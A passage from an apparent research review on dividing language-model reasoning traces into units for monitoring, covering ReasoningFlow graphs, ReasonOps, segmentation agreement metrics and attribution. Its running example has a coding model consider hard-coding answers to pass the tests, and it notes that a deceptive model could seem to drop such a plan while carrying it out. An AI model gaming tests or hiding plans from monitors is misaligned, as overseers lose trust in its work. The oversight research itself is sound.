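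Adding a missing premise improves the argument if the premise is an ordinary fact, such as that the three tests are the only ones the code has to pass. The regress starts only when the new premise is just that the conclusion follows from the others.

Achilles has to make the Tortoise draw the conclusion, whereas an overseer only has to judge whether the conclusion follows, and can do this by asking whether *C* is true. ARES already does something similar when it estimates whether earlier claims entail the next one. So a monitor can evaluate an inferential move by checking a claim about it, as long as it doesn't assume that the model made the move because the claim is true.

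Finally, the argument gives no reason to expect each inference to have its own stretch of text. The Tortoise agrees to everything in the notebook, so nothing written there can show whether it has made the inference. Likewise, the word "so" in a reasoning trace shows that the model presented one claim as following from another, but not that it reached its conclusion that way.

### What the example trace leaves unstated

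Each of the three moves in the example trace depends on something the model didn't write.

| Move | What is unstated | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| From the number of tests to the possibility of hard-coding | These are the only tests the code has to pass. | There may be hidden tests. |
| From the user's request to the rejection of hard-coding | The request matters more than an easy pass. The conclusion, "so I should not hard-code", is also missing. | The model may have set the idea aside without rejecting it. |
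| From the effect of sorting to the plan to sort first | The original order of the list doesn't matter. | Sorting loses that order, and the user may need it. |

The unstated premise about order is the most likely source of a bug in the finished program. Sorting does put duplicates side by side, so a monitor that checked the sentences, clauses or claims for truth could approve all of them and miss the problem. A monitor that examined how the model got from this fact about sorting to its plan would have a reason to look for the missing premise.

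A search for an inference's unstated premise may not find a unique answer. If a step discards the order of a list, the missing premise could be that order doesn't matter or that a later step will restore it, or the model's reasoning may not have involved order at all. A charitable reader will supply a premise that makes the reasoning sound, while a suspicious one may supply a worse premise. Some inferences arguably have no missing premise. A reader can get from "the list has three items" to "the list isn't empty" just by understanding the words. Two researchers with different theories of inference could therefore count different numbers of unstated premises in the same trace.

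A researcher can't delete or resample a premise that isn't in the text, but can add one. For example, they could insert "The output must keep the original order" before the sentence about sorting and generate new continuations. If the model stops choosing to sort, its plan was sensitive to whether order mattered. But the experiment wouldn't show that the model had considered order in the original trace.

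### How *ReasoningFlow* represents moves

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee and colleagues, June 2026) represents a trace as a graph whose nodes are pieces of text and whose links are relations between them. Most nodes are sentences, but Lee and colleagues split a sentence when its clauses have different functions, such as an assumption and its consequence, or an answer and a comment that the answer seems plausible.

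Each node in the trace has one of eight labels. A separate label, Context, covers the text the user provides.

| Node label | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Introduces what comes next | I'll sort the list. |
| Fact | Adds general knowledge that doesn't depend on the task | Sorting puts equal items side by side. |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier nodes | So the second 4 is a duplicate. |
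| Restatement | Repeats earlier content | The user asked for code that works on any list. |
| Assumption | Introduces a premise that may be false | Suppose the list is empty. |
| Example | Illustrates a general idea | Take the list 4, 1, 4. |
| Reflection | Comments on earlier nodes | That seems right. |
| Conclusion | Gives an answer to the user's question | The final program is as follows. |

The links have 14 labels, which fall into four groups:

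| Group | Links |
|---|---|
| Reason | *infer* (premise to result), *execute* (plan to the step that carries it out), *restate* (original to repetition), *elaborate-fact* (general fact to a more specific one), *exemplify* (concept to example) |
| Plan | *proceed* (content to the plan it motivates), *verify* (statement to a plan to check it), *decompose* (plan to a smaller part of the plan), *backtrack* (plan to an alternative plan) |
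| Reflect | *positive*, *negative* and *uncertain* (statement to a comment that affirms it, rejects it or expresses uncertainty) |
| Validate | *support* (statement to an independently derived statement of the same thing), *attack* (statement to one that contradicts or corrects it) |

In the example trace, an annotator could treat hard-coding and sorting as two plans and join them with a *backtrack* link. They could then add a *proceed* link from the user's request to the sorting plan, because the request explains why the model needed an alternative. The graph would show that the model changed plans even though it never wrote "so I should not hard-code".

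Links always run from earlier text to later text, because a model writes left to right and later words can't influence earlier ones. For each node, the annotator looks for the smallest set of earlier nodes a reader needs to judge it. In a preview of the scheme, Lee and colleagues specified that this set must include whatever a pronoun refers to and the definition of every symbol. A monitor can therefore read "so I'll start there" together with the clause about sorting, without rewriting either as a standalone claim.

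The direction rule causes trouble when a reason comes after the conclusion it supports. Suppose a model writes, "I'll sort the list first. That puts duplicates side by side." The second sentence gives the reason for the plan, but the rule doesn't allow a link from the reason back to the plan. If the model joins the sentences with "because", the instructions for automatic annotation don't allow splitting them, so the inference stays inside a single node.

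The same can happen when the reason comes first. The instructions separate a general fact from the reasoning based on it, but keep the two together when the fact comes from the task. "The tests only check three lists, so I could hard-code the answers" might therefore remain one node, with no link to represent the inference, even though it is one of the moves an overseer would most like to see. Whether *ReasoningFlow* represents an inference as a link depends partly on how the model words it.

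### Why Lee and colleagues rejected discourse trees

Links can't cross in the trees of Rhetorical Structure Theory, but reasoning traces often need links that do. Suppose the model in the example goes on to write, "Any list could include an empty one," which draws on the user's request. A link from the request to this new sentence would cross the *backtrack* link from hard-coding to sorting, because each link has one end between the two ends of the other.

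Lee and colleagues calculated that eliminating crossings would require removing about 42.6% of the links in their dataset. They therefore chose a directed acyclic graph, in which links can cross and a node can have several successors, but no path returns to its starting node. They also found that existing discourse labels didn't adequately cover behaviour such as verification, which is rare in news articles and persuasive essays.

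The 42.6% figure depends on Lee and colleagues' rule that every node should be linked to all the context needed to judge it. Rhetorical Structure Theory has a different aim and can relate whole groups of clauses to one another, so a tree might express some of the same connections in another way. The figure shows that a tree can't hold the links Lee and colleagues wanted, but not that it would lose 42.6% of what an overseer needs to know.

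### What happened to the errors

Lee and colleagues hand-annotated 31 traces containing about 2,100 nodes. The traces covered mathematics, physics and chemistry, and annotators agreed closely on the labels and links. Language models then annotated 1,260 more traces, containing 247,700 nodes. Three reasoning models and two ordinary ones produced these traces by each answering 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 advanced science questions and 24 questions about debatable policies. On average, a node had between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links, depending on the model and the task.

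To study errors in mathematics and science, Lee and colleagues had a language model judge whether each Reasoning node was correct. They gave the judge the question and the nodes within two links of the one it was judging. They then followed the links forward from each error to see whether it reached a final answer. The table shows the results for the three reasoning models. The reported percentages match an average that weights the six combinations of model and test set equally. Pooling the errors gives more weight to science, which had far more of them.

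| Where the error led | Reported average | All 8,134 errors pooled |
|---|---|---|
| It never connected to a final answer | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| It fed a correct answer | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| It fed a wrong answer | 14.4% | 11.2% |

This is the strongest evidence that links can help with monitoring. A monitor that judged every unit separately would raise many alarms about mistakes the model had already abandoned. By following links, an overseer could focus on errors that might have affected the answer. Following links might also help with misbehaviour. In the example trace, it would let a monitor detect that the model switched to another plan, instead of flagging the trace just because it mentions hard-coding. But Lee and colleagues studied mistakes, not cheating, and a model that intends to deceive might appear to drop a plan and carry it out anyway.

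The researchers checked 30 of the unconnected errors by hand. Three were unconnected only because the annotation had missed a link. Most of the others were in approaches the model had abandoned or in steps it had corrected. The judge's error labels are less certain. Of the 153 errors it reported, the researchers considered 61.4% clear errors, 19.0% errors to some extent, and the remaining fifth or so not errors.

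Most errors still went unused when GPT-5.1 replaced the original annotating models on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces (89.7%, compared with 89.3% before). However, the share of errors that contributed to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share that contributed to a correct one rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The errors that led to wrong answers are the ones an overseer would care about most, and their share depended heavily on which model drew the links. Lee and colleagues think this is partly because GPT-5.1 misses more links.

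The links also helped distinguish kinds of self-correction. On average, models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace and complete answers 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was correct 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. Labels for individual sentences could show that a model was checking something, but not what it was checking or which step replaced which.

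### Finding moves from the first three words

Lee, Queen and Zou (May 2026) identified kinds of move in *ReasonOps* without choosing them in advance. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks and looked at the first three words of every sentence. They kept an opening if it appeared in at least 100 traces and on at least three benchmarks, and if all three words were among the 2,000 most common in the collection. These filters excluded phrases such as "the double bond", which indicate the subject matter but not what the model is doing.

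They then used an embedding model and a clustering algorithm to group the remaining 5,464 openings by meaning. The researchers chose seven clusters because that number gave the best agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the procedure wasn't entirely free of a language model's judgement. They named the clusters as follows:

| Move | Typical openings |
|---|---|
| Initiating | let me think, let me check |
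| Qualifying | hmm, but the problem |
| Grounding | the question is, looking at |
| Inferring | so the answer, thus final answer |
| Hypothesising | alternatively perhaps, for example if |
| Backtracking | wait, wait no |
| Constraining | we need to, so we need |

A unit begins at a sentence with a recognised opening and continues until the next such sentence. Once the list of openings exists, labelling a trace takes less than a millisecond.

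To test the categories, the researchers gave three language models the name and description of each cluster, along with 12 typical openings, and asked them to classify 350 units. The models were right 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. This shows that the names suit the clusters. It's weaker evidence that the clusters are real kinds of reasoning, because every unit starts with an opening like those on the list, and a model could match the wording without following the argument.

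Lee, Queen and Zou also used the sequence of moves to predict whether an answer was correct. They measured how often a small model ranked a correct attempt at a problem above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Across six benchmarks combined, the model scored 0.701 given the labels for the whole trace and 0.664 given only those for the first half. Counting units that began with "wait" scored about 0.60. Asking the model that wrote the trace to judge its own reasoning scored 0.512.

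The prediction is impressive for a method that does not use the content of the sentences, but its accuracy may not come entirely from the quality of the reasoning. The models that attempted the same problems have distinctive styles. A classifier given the moves and some of the wording identified which of the 12 models had written a trace 79.9% of the time. A predictor could therefore gain some accuracy by recognising the stronger models.

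The method also can't find moves that begin in the middle of a sentence, a limitation Lee, Queen and Zou acknowledge. In the example trace, this rules out "so I could hard-code the answers" and "so I'll start there". If the model had put full stops before them, both could have counted.

Even where *ReasonOps* finds a move, it doesn't identify what the move connects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that, in a sample of 1,294 moves *ReasonOps* labeled "backtracking", 85.4% only rechecked a calculation or a specific claim and 1.6% abandoned the current strategy. *ReasoningFlow* would generally use *verify* links for the rechecks and *backtrack* links for the changes of strategy. An overseer needs that distinction to tell whether a model gave up a plan to cheat.

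### Whole strategies as moves

*SHAPE of Thinking* (August 2026) uses much larger units, based on research into how students solve mathematics problems. Each unit is the longest unbroken stretch of text that expresses a particular problem-solving strategy, such as working backward from the goal or dividing a problem into cases. The instructions to the segmenting model call this unit a "Plan-Execution Cycle" because it keeps a plan together with its execution. The researchers annotated 48 traces themselves, grouping 7,565 sentences into 1,598 units, or about 4.7 sentences per unit.

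Units of this size can show whether a model changes its approach when the problem changes. The researchers compared mathematics problems with two altered versions, one that the original method could still solve and one that required a different method. All six models were less accurate on the second version than on the first (Qwen3-8B scored 84%, down from 94%), but their mix of strategies also changed more. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models were merely repeating a familiar method. Counting correct sentences or claims wouldn't have revealed the change in strategies.

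The disadvantage is that the boundaries depend on how someone interprets the strategy. The segmenting model has to justify each boundary by naming the strategies on either side, so it divides the trace and labels the parts together, while argument mining keeps these decisions separate. Strategies can also overlap. In one trace, a model tested its counting method on a small range of numbers. The annotators disagreed about whether it was exploring particular cases, confirming a result by another method or simplifying the problem, and eventually kept all three labels.

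In the example trace, hard-coding and sorting are different strategies, so one would expect a boundary between them. But it isn't clear which side of the boundary the sentence about the user's request belongs on, because it ends one strategy and motivates the other. *ReasoningFlow* can keep that sentence as its own node and link it to the sorting plan.

### Whether the links are worth their cost

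Annotating the 1,260 traces for *ReasoningFlow* cost about $2,600 in fees for Google's Gemini models, or roughly $2 per trace. Lee and colleagues expect smaller, specialised models to reduce the cost. Still, developers who want to monitor millions of traces would find $2 per trace hard to justify when *ReasonOps* can label its whole collection in under two minutes.

Links are also harder for language models to identify than labels. Given the boundaries, the best model for each task achieved an F1 against human annotations of 0.865 for node labels but only 0.646 for links. A missing link can matter more than a wrong label because it can break the path between an error and the answer it caused.

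Some of the difficulty is probably unavoidable, since identifying a link means interpreting the text. Chesñevar and colleagues found it too hard to agree on a definition of "argument", so they left the definition open. They also point out that Toulmin's account doesn't settle whether an exception attacks a claim or the warrant for it. Annotators of reasoning traces face similar choices. A detailed guide can make their answers consistent, but those answers may still be wrong about the model.

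The most serious doubt is whether the links follow the order in which the model reasoned. In the example trace, a reader will link the fact about sorting to the plan to sort, but the model may have been about to choose sorting anyway and written the fact as a justification. To find out, a researcher could resample the clause stating the fact and see whether the plan changes. Lee and colleagues compared their links with the effects of masking attention between steps, and found that the links matched those effects little better than if each step had been linked to the nearest ones.

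Repetition causes a related problem. If a model states the user's request early in a trace and repeats it just before deciding what to do, annotators following the guide link the decision to the original statement. This is a reasonable way to keep the graph tidy, but the model may have relied on the repetition instead. Deleting the original might then change nothing, and a researcher who trusted the link would wrongly conclude that the request didn't matter.

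Lee and colleagues note that many uses need only part of the annotation, so an overseer can benefit from this approach without linking a whole trace. A monitor could first look for troubling sentences or clauses, such as "so I could hard-code the answers", and then identify which later pieces take up the idea or reject it. In a trace with hundreds of nodes, this means checking only hundreds of possible links from each troubling node, instead of every pair. The monitor would miss any troubling move that the model never put into words.

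## Whether people and programs agree on where units begin and end

Someone has to decide where each piece of a trace begins and ends before a researcher can link the pieces, score them or check whether they are true. If two annotators divide a trace differently, their results describe different pieces of text, even if they understand the reasoning in the same way. How often people and programs put the boundaries in the same places depends a good deal on how one counts agreement.

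### Why raw agreement misleads

A researcher can compare two divisions of a text by checking, at each place where a boundary could go, whether both have one or neither does. The example trace has 34 words, so there are 33 places between words. The six-unit division that follows Carlson and Marcu's rules has boundaries at five of them. The five-unit division, which keeps "that works on any list" with the clause before it, has boundaries at four. The two divisions agree at 32 of the 33 places, or 97%.

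The three-sentence division seems almost as close. It lacks three of the six-unit division's five boundaries, yet the two agree at 30 places, or 91%. An annotator who placed no boundaries would still agree with the six-unit division at 28 places, or 85%. Fournier and Inkpen (2012) note in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* that annotators mostly judge that there is no boundary, and they can agree on those judgements without reading the text.

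Cohen's kappa, a standard coefficient of agreement, corrects for this:

*κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)*.

*Aₒ* is the share of places where the annotators agree. *Aₑ* is the share where they would agree if each had placed the same number of boundaries at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For the five-unit and six-unit divisions, the probability that both have a boundary at a given place by chance is 4/33 × 5/33, and the probability that neither does is 29/33 × 28/33. Their sum, *Aₑ*, is 0.764, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.87. For the three-sentence and six-unit divisions, *Aₑ* is 0.806 and kappa is 0.53. For the annotator who placed no boundaries, kappa is 0.

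Kappa also depends on which places count as possible boundaries. Suppose the researcher considers only the five places in the example trace where one clause meets the next. The five-unit and six-unit divisions agree at four of these. But because the six-unit division has a boundary at all five, four agreements are also expected by chance. Kappa therefore falls from 0.87 to 0, although neither division has changed.

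A simpler measure counts only the places where at least one annotator marked a boundary. There are five such places, and both annotators marked four of them, or 80%. The three-sentence and six-unit divisions share two of five boundaries, or 40%.

### Boundaries that nearly match

Suppose two annotators both separate the observation about the tests from the idea of hard-coding, but one leaves "so" at the end of the first unit. They agree that there is a boundary but place it one word apart. Kappa counts this as two disagreements, one at each position, and comes to 0.76. If one annotator instead omits the boundary before "that works on any list", kappa is 0.87, so it is lower for the smaller disagreement.

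**WindowDiff**, which Pevzner and Hearst proposed in 2002, is more lenient. It treats one division as the reference, slides a window along the text and counts the windows in which the two divisions have different numbers of boundaries:

*WD = (1/M) Σᵢ [b(Rᵢ) ≠ b(Hᵢ)]*.

*M* is the number of windows, and *b(Rᵢ)* and *b(Hᵢ)* are the numbers of boundaries that the reference and the other division have in window *i*. The bracket equals 1 when these numbers differ and 0 when they match, so a perfect score is 0. The window is usually half as long as the average unit in the reference. With the six-unit division as the reference, that is about three words, and *M* is 31 for the example trace. A missing boundary changes the count in three windows, while a boundary misplaced by one word changes it in only two.

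Fournier and Inkpen object that the result depends heavily on the window's length, and that the method needs a "true" reference even though annotators often disagree. Both problems appear in the example trace. If the six-unit division is the reference, the three-sentence division has a WindowDiff of 0.29. Swapping the two doubles the window's length and raises the WindowDiff to 0.57. Errors near the start or end of a text also count for less, because fewer windows cover them.

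**Segmentation similarity**, their own measure, treats neither division as the correct one. It counts the edits needed to turn one division into the other, where adding a boundary, removing one, or moving one to the next position each counts as one edit. The score is the share of possible boundaries that need no edit. It is 32/33, or 0.97, for both the missing boundary and the misplaced one.

This measure still gives credit for blank places, and the correction for chance that Fournier and Inkpen propose hardly helps. They estimate chance agreement only from the boundaries that annotators placed, because a blank may mean that the annotator decided against a boundary or never considered one. Under their version of a coefficient called Scott's pi, the annotator who placed no boundaries in the example trace still scores 0.85.

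**Boundary similarity**, which Fournier introduced in 2013, uses the same edits but compares them with the number of boundaries the annotators placed, counting a matched or slightly misplaced pair once. Places where no annotator put a boundary therefore no longer raise the score. The table compares several divisions of the example trace with the six-unit division, which is the reference for WindowDiff. For boundary similarity, it counts a misplaced boundary as half an error.

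| Division | Places that agree | Cohen's kappa | WindowDiff (0 is best) | Boundary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five units | 32 of 33 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Six units, one boundary a word late | 31 of 33 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Three sentences | 30 of 33 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| No boundaries | 28 of 33 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

All these measures assume that the units cover the whole text and have no labels. In argument mining, annotators choose which stretches to mark and also say what each one is. **Krippendorff's unitised alpha** handles this case. Like other versions of alpha, it is

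*α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ*,

where *Dₒ* is the disagreement observed and *Dₑ* the disagreement expected by chance. It treats the text as a line of small units, such as tokens, and compares the stretches that annotators marked along it. One number therefore covers both boundaries and labels, and a low value doesn't reveal which of them caused the trouble.

### How well annotators agree on human text

People can agree closely on discourse units when they have detailed rules. In *Extending Automatic Discourse Segmentation for Texts in Spanish to Catalan* (da Cunha, SanJuan and colleagues, 2017), two experienced linguists independently divided 20 abstracts from a sports medicine journal. They agreed on 264 boundaries and disagreed on 23, which is 92% agreement if places where neither marked a boundary are excluded. Nearly all the disagreements were slips, and the linguists resolved every one by discussion.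 Kappa was 0.96 when every word counted as a possible boundary and 0.87 when only clauses did.

The 92% includes easy cases, such as the ends of sentences. The final version of the corpus has 280 units in 183 sentences, so only 97 boundaries fall inside sentences. If the linguists agreed on the end of every sentence, they agreed on 81 boundaries inside sentences and disagreed on 23, or about 78% agreement. This figure is more relevant to choosing between sentences and clauses.

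A program that applied similar rules did worse. It found 85% of the boundaries in the agreed version, but only 68% of the boundaries it placed were correct. Its main mistake was splitting single clauses at "and".

In *Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese*, Watahiki, Doi and colleagues (2026) used less tidy material: transcripts of interviews with people caring for relatives with dementia. Three annotators divided the answers into clauses, with an average boundary similarity of 0.80. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement coefficient for more than two annotators, was also 0.80 when calculated from boundary similarity.

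A coefficient that fully corrected for chance would be close to zero for random divisions. When Watahiki and colleagues compared two random divisions with about as many boundaries as the human ones, kappa was 0.30. The annotators' kappa of 0.80 is far higher, but it is less impressive than it looks because random divisions already score 0.30.

The same annotators agreed much less about larger units, with a kappa of only about 0.17 for where each narrative began and ended. A narrative might start when the speaker sets a scene and stop when the interviewer responds to the story, so annotators have to interpret the conversation to find its boundaries. The researchers eventually settled these boundaries by discussion. They also cite a study by Mildner and Tamir (2024) that divided transcripts into "units of thought", the smallest pieces that can stand alone as thoughts, and reported a kappa of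 0.58. These units sound closest to what many researchers want from a reasoning trace, but agreement on them was well below agreement on clauses.

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, studied online writing about educational topics such as homeschooling. Three annotators marked claims, premises and three other parts of arguments. They labelled whole sentences by default, and marked smaller pieces only when a sentence contained several of these parts or the software had divided the text wrongly. Their agreement, measured by unitised alpha, was 0.48 overall, 0.60 for comments and forum posts, and 0.09 for blog posts and articles. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from only 16 blog posts and articles.

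Some of the disagreement was about how finely to divide an argument. In one comment, a parent defends public schools in two sentences, first for their links with the local community and then for teaching children to contribute to society. One annotator marked two premises and another marked one. Habernal and Gurevych call such decisions subjective, and a rule seems unlikely to settle them because both readings are reasonable.

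Longer texts may also be harder to annotate consistently. Agreement fell as comments got longer (a correlation of −0.64), though length made almost no difference for forum posts. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* is about six times as long as the blog posts, which averaged 712 tokens.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The agreement scores for Catalan abstracts (0.87), Japanese interviews (0.80) and web arguments (0.48) were calculated differently, so they can't be used to rank how hard these texts are to divide. The Catalan kappa gives no credit for near misses, and it would be 0.96 if the researchers had reported only the word-based calculation. The Japanese kappa gives credit for near misses, and random divisions score 0.30 on it. The score for web arguments also reflects disagreements about labels.

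A single measure can give very different results for the same annotations. For claims alone, Habernal and Gurevych obtained a unitised alpha of 0.541 when they joined all the documents into one long text, but 0.253 when they averaged the values for individual documents. They preferred the joined text because the values for individual documents varied enormously.

Comparisons within one study are safer. The Japanese annotators' agreement, calculated with the same measure on the same interviews, was 0.80 for clauses and 0.17 for narratives. This suggests people would agree more readily on the clauses in a reasoning trace than on larger units such as the strategies in *SHAPE of Thinking*, whose boundaries also depend on interpretation. However, interviews and abstracts do not contain long derivations or code, where the rules for clauses offer little help.

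### What studies of reasoning traces have checked

The annotators who tested *ReasoningFlow* agreed closely on labels and links, but Lee and colleagues had given them all the same node boundaries. This was sensible for testing labels and links, since Watahiki and colleagues found that misaligned narratives seriously affected how their annotators classified clauses, and so separated identifying narratives from classifying clauses. But anyone who applies *ReasoningFlow* to a new trace has to identify the nodes first, and the published agreement figures don't measure disagreement at that stage.

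Lee and colleagues also compared the human boundaries with a language model's. In 95.6% of the mismatches, one side had split a sentence that the other had left whole. The model made the extra split in 64.2% of these cases. They don't report how often the boundaries matched, so we can't tell how common mismatches were. Most mismatches fall inside sentences partly because the scheme doesn't allow a node to be longer than a sentence.

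They argue that these mismatches have little effect on the graph's overall structure, and give an example in which an extra node leaves the other connections mostly unchanged. This is reassuring for someone studying the shape of the reasoning, but less so for someone scoring each node, because an extra split replaces one score with two.

Language models also have trouble copying a trace while they divide it. Lee and colleagues often found that the pieces a model returned didn't match the original text, or that one piece ran to more than 10,000 characters. They now first divide the trace by rule, cutting only at blank lines where the text before ends with a full stop and the text after starts with a capital letter. A model then divides these pieces further, and a program matches any altered wording to the original.

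*Reasoning Jury* describes similar problems. A strong model may divide the same trace differently on each run, and may also change the text. Changes to the text are particularly dangerous in monitoring. If the segmenting model tidied "so I could hard-code the answers" into "so I could consider the answers", the monitor would miss the only mention of the shortcut. *Reasoning Jury* therefore cuts at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, almost the same rule that Lee and colleagues use for their first division. Requiring the punctuation makes cuts less likely to fall in the middle of code or a derivation.

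In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared a rule for dividing traces with a model's divisions. Their system, CoT2Graph, starts a new node at words and phrases such as "Therefore", "However" and "Wait", then joins any piece shorter than 100 characters to the text after it. They applied it to 545 traces that a small DeepSeek model wrote on science questions, and used GPT-5 Mini's division of the same traces as the reference. Of the rule's nodes, 91.5% matched the reference, 8.4% should have been split further, and fewer than 0.1% were too small.

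The match is close, but the two methods weren't independent. Banfi and colleagues compiled the word list partly from keywords that GPT-5 Mini extracted from some of the traces, then used the same model to check the resulting rule. The match was also worse in some traces than the average suggests. In about 13% of all traces, more than 10% of the nodes were wrong.

Almost all the errors are missing boundaries, as expected from a rule that joins short pieces. The first sentence of the example trace has 67 characters, so CoT2Graph would join it to the next one. That would put the idea of hard-coding and the objection to it in the same node.

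Banfi and colleagues first tried to find boundaries by meaning, using sentence embeddings. None of the several algorithms they tested produced boundaries stable enough to use. The groupings often depended more on sentence length and stock phrases than on the content of the reasoning. Banfi and colleagues call the task "underdetermined" because two neighbouring sentences may be separate steps, fragments of one calculation or a step and some connecting words. If they are right, annotators would still disagree in some cases, however carefully they worked.

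### When a repeatable rule finds the wrong units

A rule is repeatable if it gives the same units every time someone applies it to the same text. It is valid if those units are the ones the researcher meant to study, such as steps in the reasoning. Splitting at blank lines is repeatable, but a recent experiment shows that this doesn't make it valid.

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier finding that a model is more likely to be right if its uncertainty about the answer falls at every step. Cochran divided each trace at blank lines, into at most eight units, and registered this rule before running the main experiment, so the results could not influence the choice. After each unit, the method generates five short continuations and measures the entropy of their answers. The study excluded any trace with fewer than two units that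 yielded an answer, because one point can't show a trend.

The share of traces lost this way ranged from 0% for a distilled DeepSeek model to 14% for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, where the study dropped 185 of 1,319. The prompt had asked the models to put each step on its own line, but the rule required a blank line between steps. Qwen added blank lines anyway and lost few traces. Mistral used single line breaks, so the rule often treated its whole solution as one unit. Cochran examined 100 of Mistral's traces, 14 of which the study would have excluded, and found that all 14 had at least two units when divided at single line breaks.

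The remaining traces were also divided too coarsely. Splitting at blank lines gave a median of 2 units for Mistral and 7 for Qwen, and splitting at single line breaks gave 8 for Mistral and 25 for Qwen. On harder problems, roughly half of Qwen's traces had at least eight units. Because the limit was eight, the last unit in those traces could contain all the remaining reasoning, however long.

The main finding still held for all three ordinary models on both sets of problems, but comparisons between models became unreliable. On GSM8K, uncertainty fell at every step in 69.3% of Mistral's traces and 56.3% of Qwen's. The difference arose partly because a trace with only two or three measurements has fewer chances to break the pattern. A reader who didn't know about the line breaks might mistake it for a difference in how the models reason. Cochran planned to repeat the analysis with single line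 breaks but has not yet done so.

Human agreement can have the same weakness, because annotators who follow the same guide will repeat its mistakes. For example, two people who followed the *ReasoningFlow* instruction not to split at "because" would agree perfectly and still leave the inference hidden inside one node.

Agreement can be low even when annotators are careful and the units are real. Fournier and Inkpen attribute many near misses to the difficulty of the task, and note that annotators often work at different levels of detail. An annotator who marks five units in the example trace and one who marks six may understand it equally well.

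Lee and colleagues, Banfi and colleagues, Cochran, and *Reasoning Jury* don't report how well people agree when they divide the same reasoning trace independently. Fournier and Inkpen suggest testing a program by measuring agreement among several people, then measuring it again with the program added as another annotator. If agreement fell, the program would be less reliable than the people. For reasoning traces, it would help to report agreement on boundaries inside sentences separately from agreement on sentence ends, and agreement on formulas and code separately from agreement on prose, so that easy boundaries didn't hide disagreement about difficult ones.

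## How the choice of unit changes attribution results

Two researchers who divide the same trace differently can disagree about what caused the answer, even if they use the same model and measure. Some of this disagreement comes from arithmetic and would remain even if every measurement were perfect.

### Why the scores of small units don't add up

Suppose a coding model writes, "The user asked for code that works on any list, and the instructions forbid hard-coding." With either clause or both, the model writes general code with probability 0.9. With neither, the probability is 0.1. If a researcher removes one clause at a time, the probability stays at 0.9 because the other clause is still there, so each clause scores 0. Removing the whole sentence lowers the probability to 0.1, so the sentence scores 0.8.

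Suppose a model is adding two numbers and writes, "x is 12 and y is 5." It needs both values, so removing either clause or the whole sentence lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1. Each clause scores 0.8, and so does the sentence.

| | Either clause is enough | Both clauses are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both clauses | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with only one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
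| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score of each clause | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the clause scores | 0 | 1.6 |
| Score of the sentence | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A researcher who scored only clauses would conclude that nothing in the first sentence mattered, and one who scored only sentences couldn't tell the two cases apart.

One remedy is to measure the effect of removing each clause across every combination of the other clauses, then average the results. In both cases the average is 0.4 per clause. In the first case, removing a clause has an effect of 0.8 when the other clause is absent and no effect when it is present, and in the second case the reverse is true. The averages add up to the sentence's score, but they don't show whether the clauses duplicate each other or depend on each other. The number of combinations also doubles with every extra unit and passes a million at 20.

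The advantage measure that Du and colleagues use is also additive, but it depends on the order of the text. Suppose that cutting the trace before a clause has the same effect as removing it. If either of two clauses is enough on its own, the first gets all the credit, because the second adds nothing. If the model needs both, the second gets all the credit.

Duplication is probably common in long traces, where models often restate the question or check a result twice. Merging clauses into sentences helps only when the duplicates are next to each other. If a model mentions the user's request in sentence 2 and again in sentence 30, removing only one mention may change nothing, and even an ordinary paragraph would be too short to contain both.

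### How averaging dilutes an effect

Some methods measure how removing one unit changes the probability of a later one, so the size of the later unit also matters. Suppose removing the user's request lowers the log probability of a later ten-token clause by 2, making it about seven times less likely. Researchers often divide such an effect by the number of tokens in the later unit, so that long units don't get high scores just for being long. If the clause is a unit by itself, the effect is 0.2 per token. If it belongs to a 40-token unit and the other 30 tokens are unaffected, the effect is 0.05 per token. A researcher who ignored effects below 0.1 per token would keep the connection in the first case and drop it in the second.

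Reporting the total avoids this dilution, since the total stays at 2 whatever the size of the unit. But a long unit can also accumulate many tiny, meaningless changes, so totals tend to favour long units.

Merging units can raise or lower attribution scores, depending on how the merged unit is used. Removing a larger unit often has more effect because more content disappears. When a researcher instead measures the effect on a larger unit's probability, that effect tends to be smaller per token.

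### What AttriCoT measures

AttriCoT, which Wei and colleagues published in June 2026, uses this kind of average. It assumes that each earlier unit adds a fixed amount to the log probability of a later one:

*Lₜ = γₜ + Σₛ wₛₜ zₛ + uₜ*.

*Lₜ* is the average log probability per token of unit *t*. *zₛ* is 1 if the earlier unit *s* is present and 0 if the researcher has removed it. The weight *wₛₜ* is the importance of *s* for *t*, *γₜ* is a baseline, and *uₜ* is the residual. The earlier units include pieces of both the user's prompt and the trace.

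By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, so each weight in the equation is just the measured fall in *Lₜ* when *s* is missing. If either of two units is enough to maintain *Lₜ*, both get a weight of zero, and the equation wrongly predicts that removing both would leave *Lₜ* unchanged.

Wei and colleagues also tried removing randomly chosen pairs of units, with as many pairs as there are units. With 100 units, this removes 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so any particular pair of duplicates has about a 2% chance of being removed together. This version did only slightly better.

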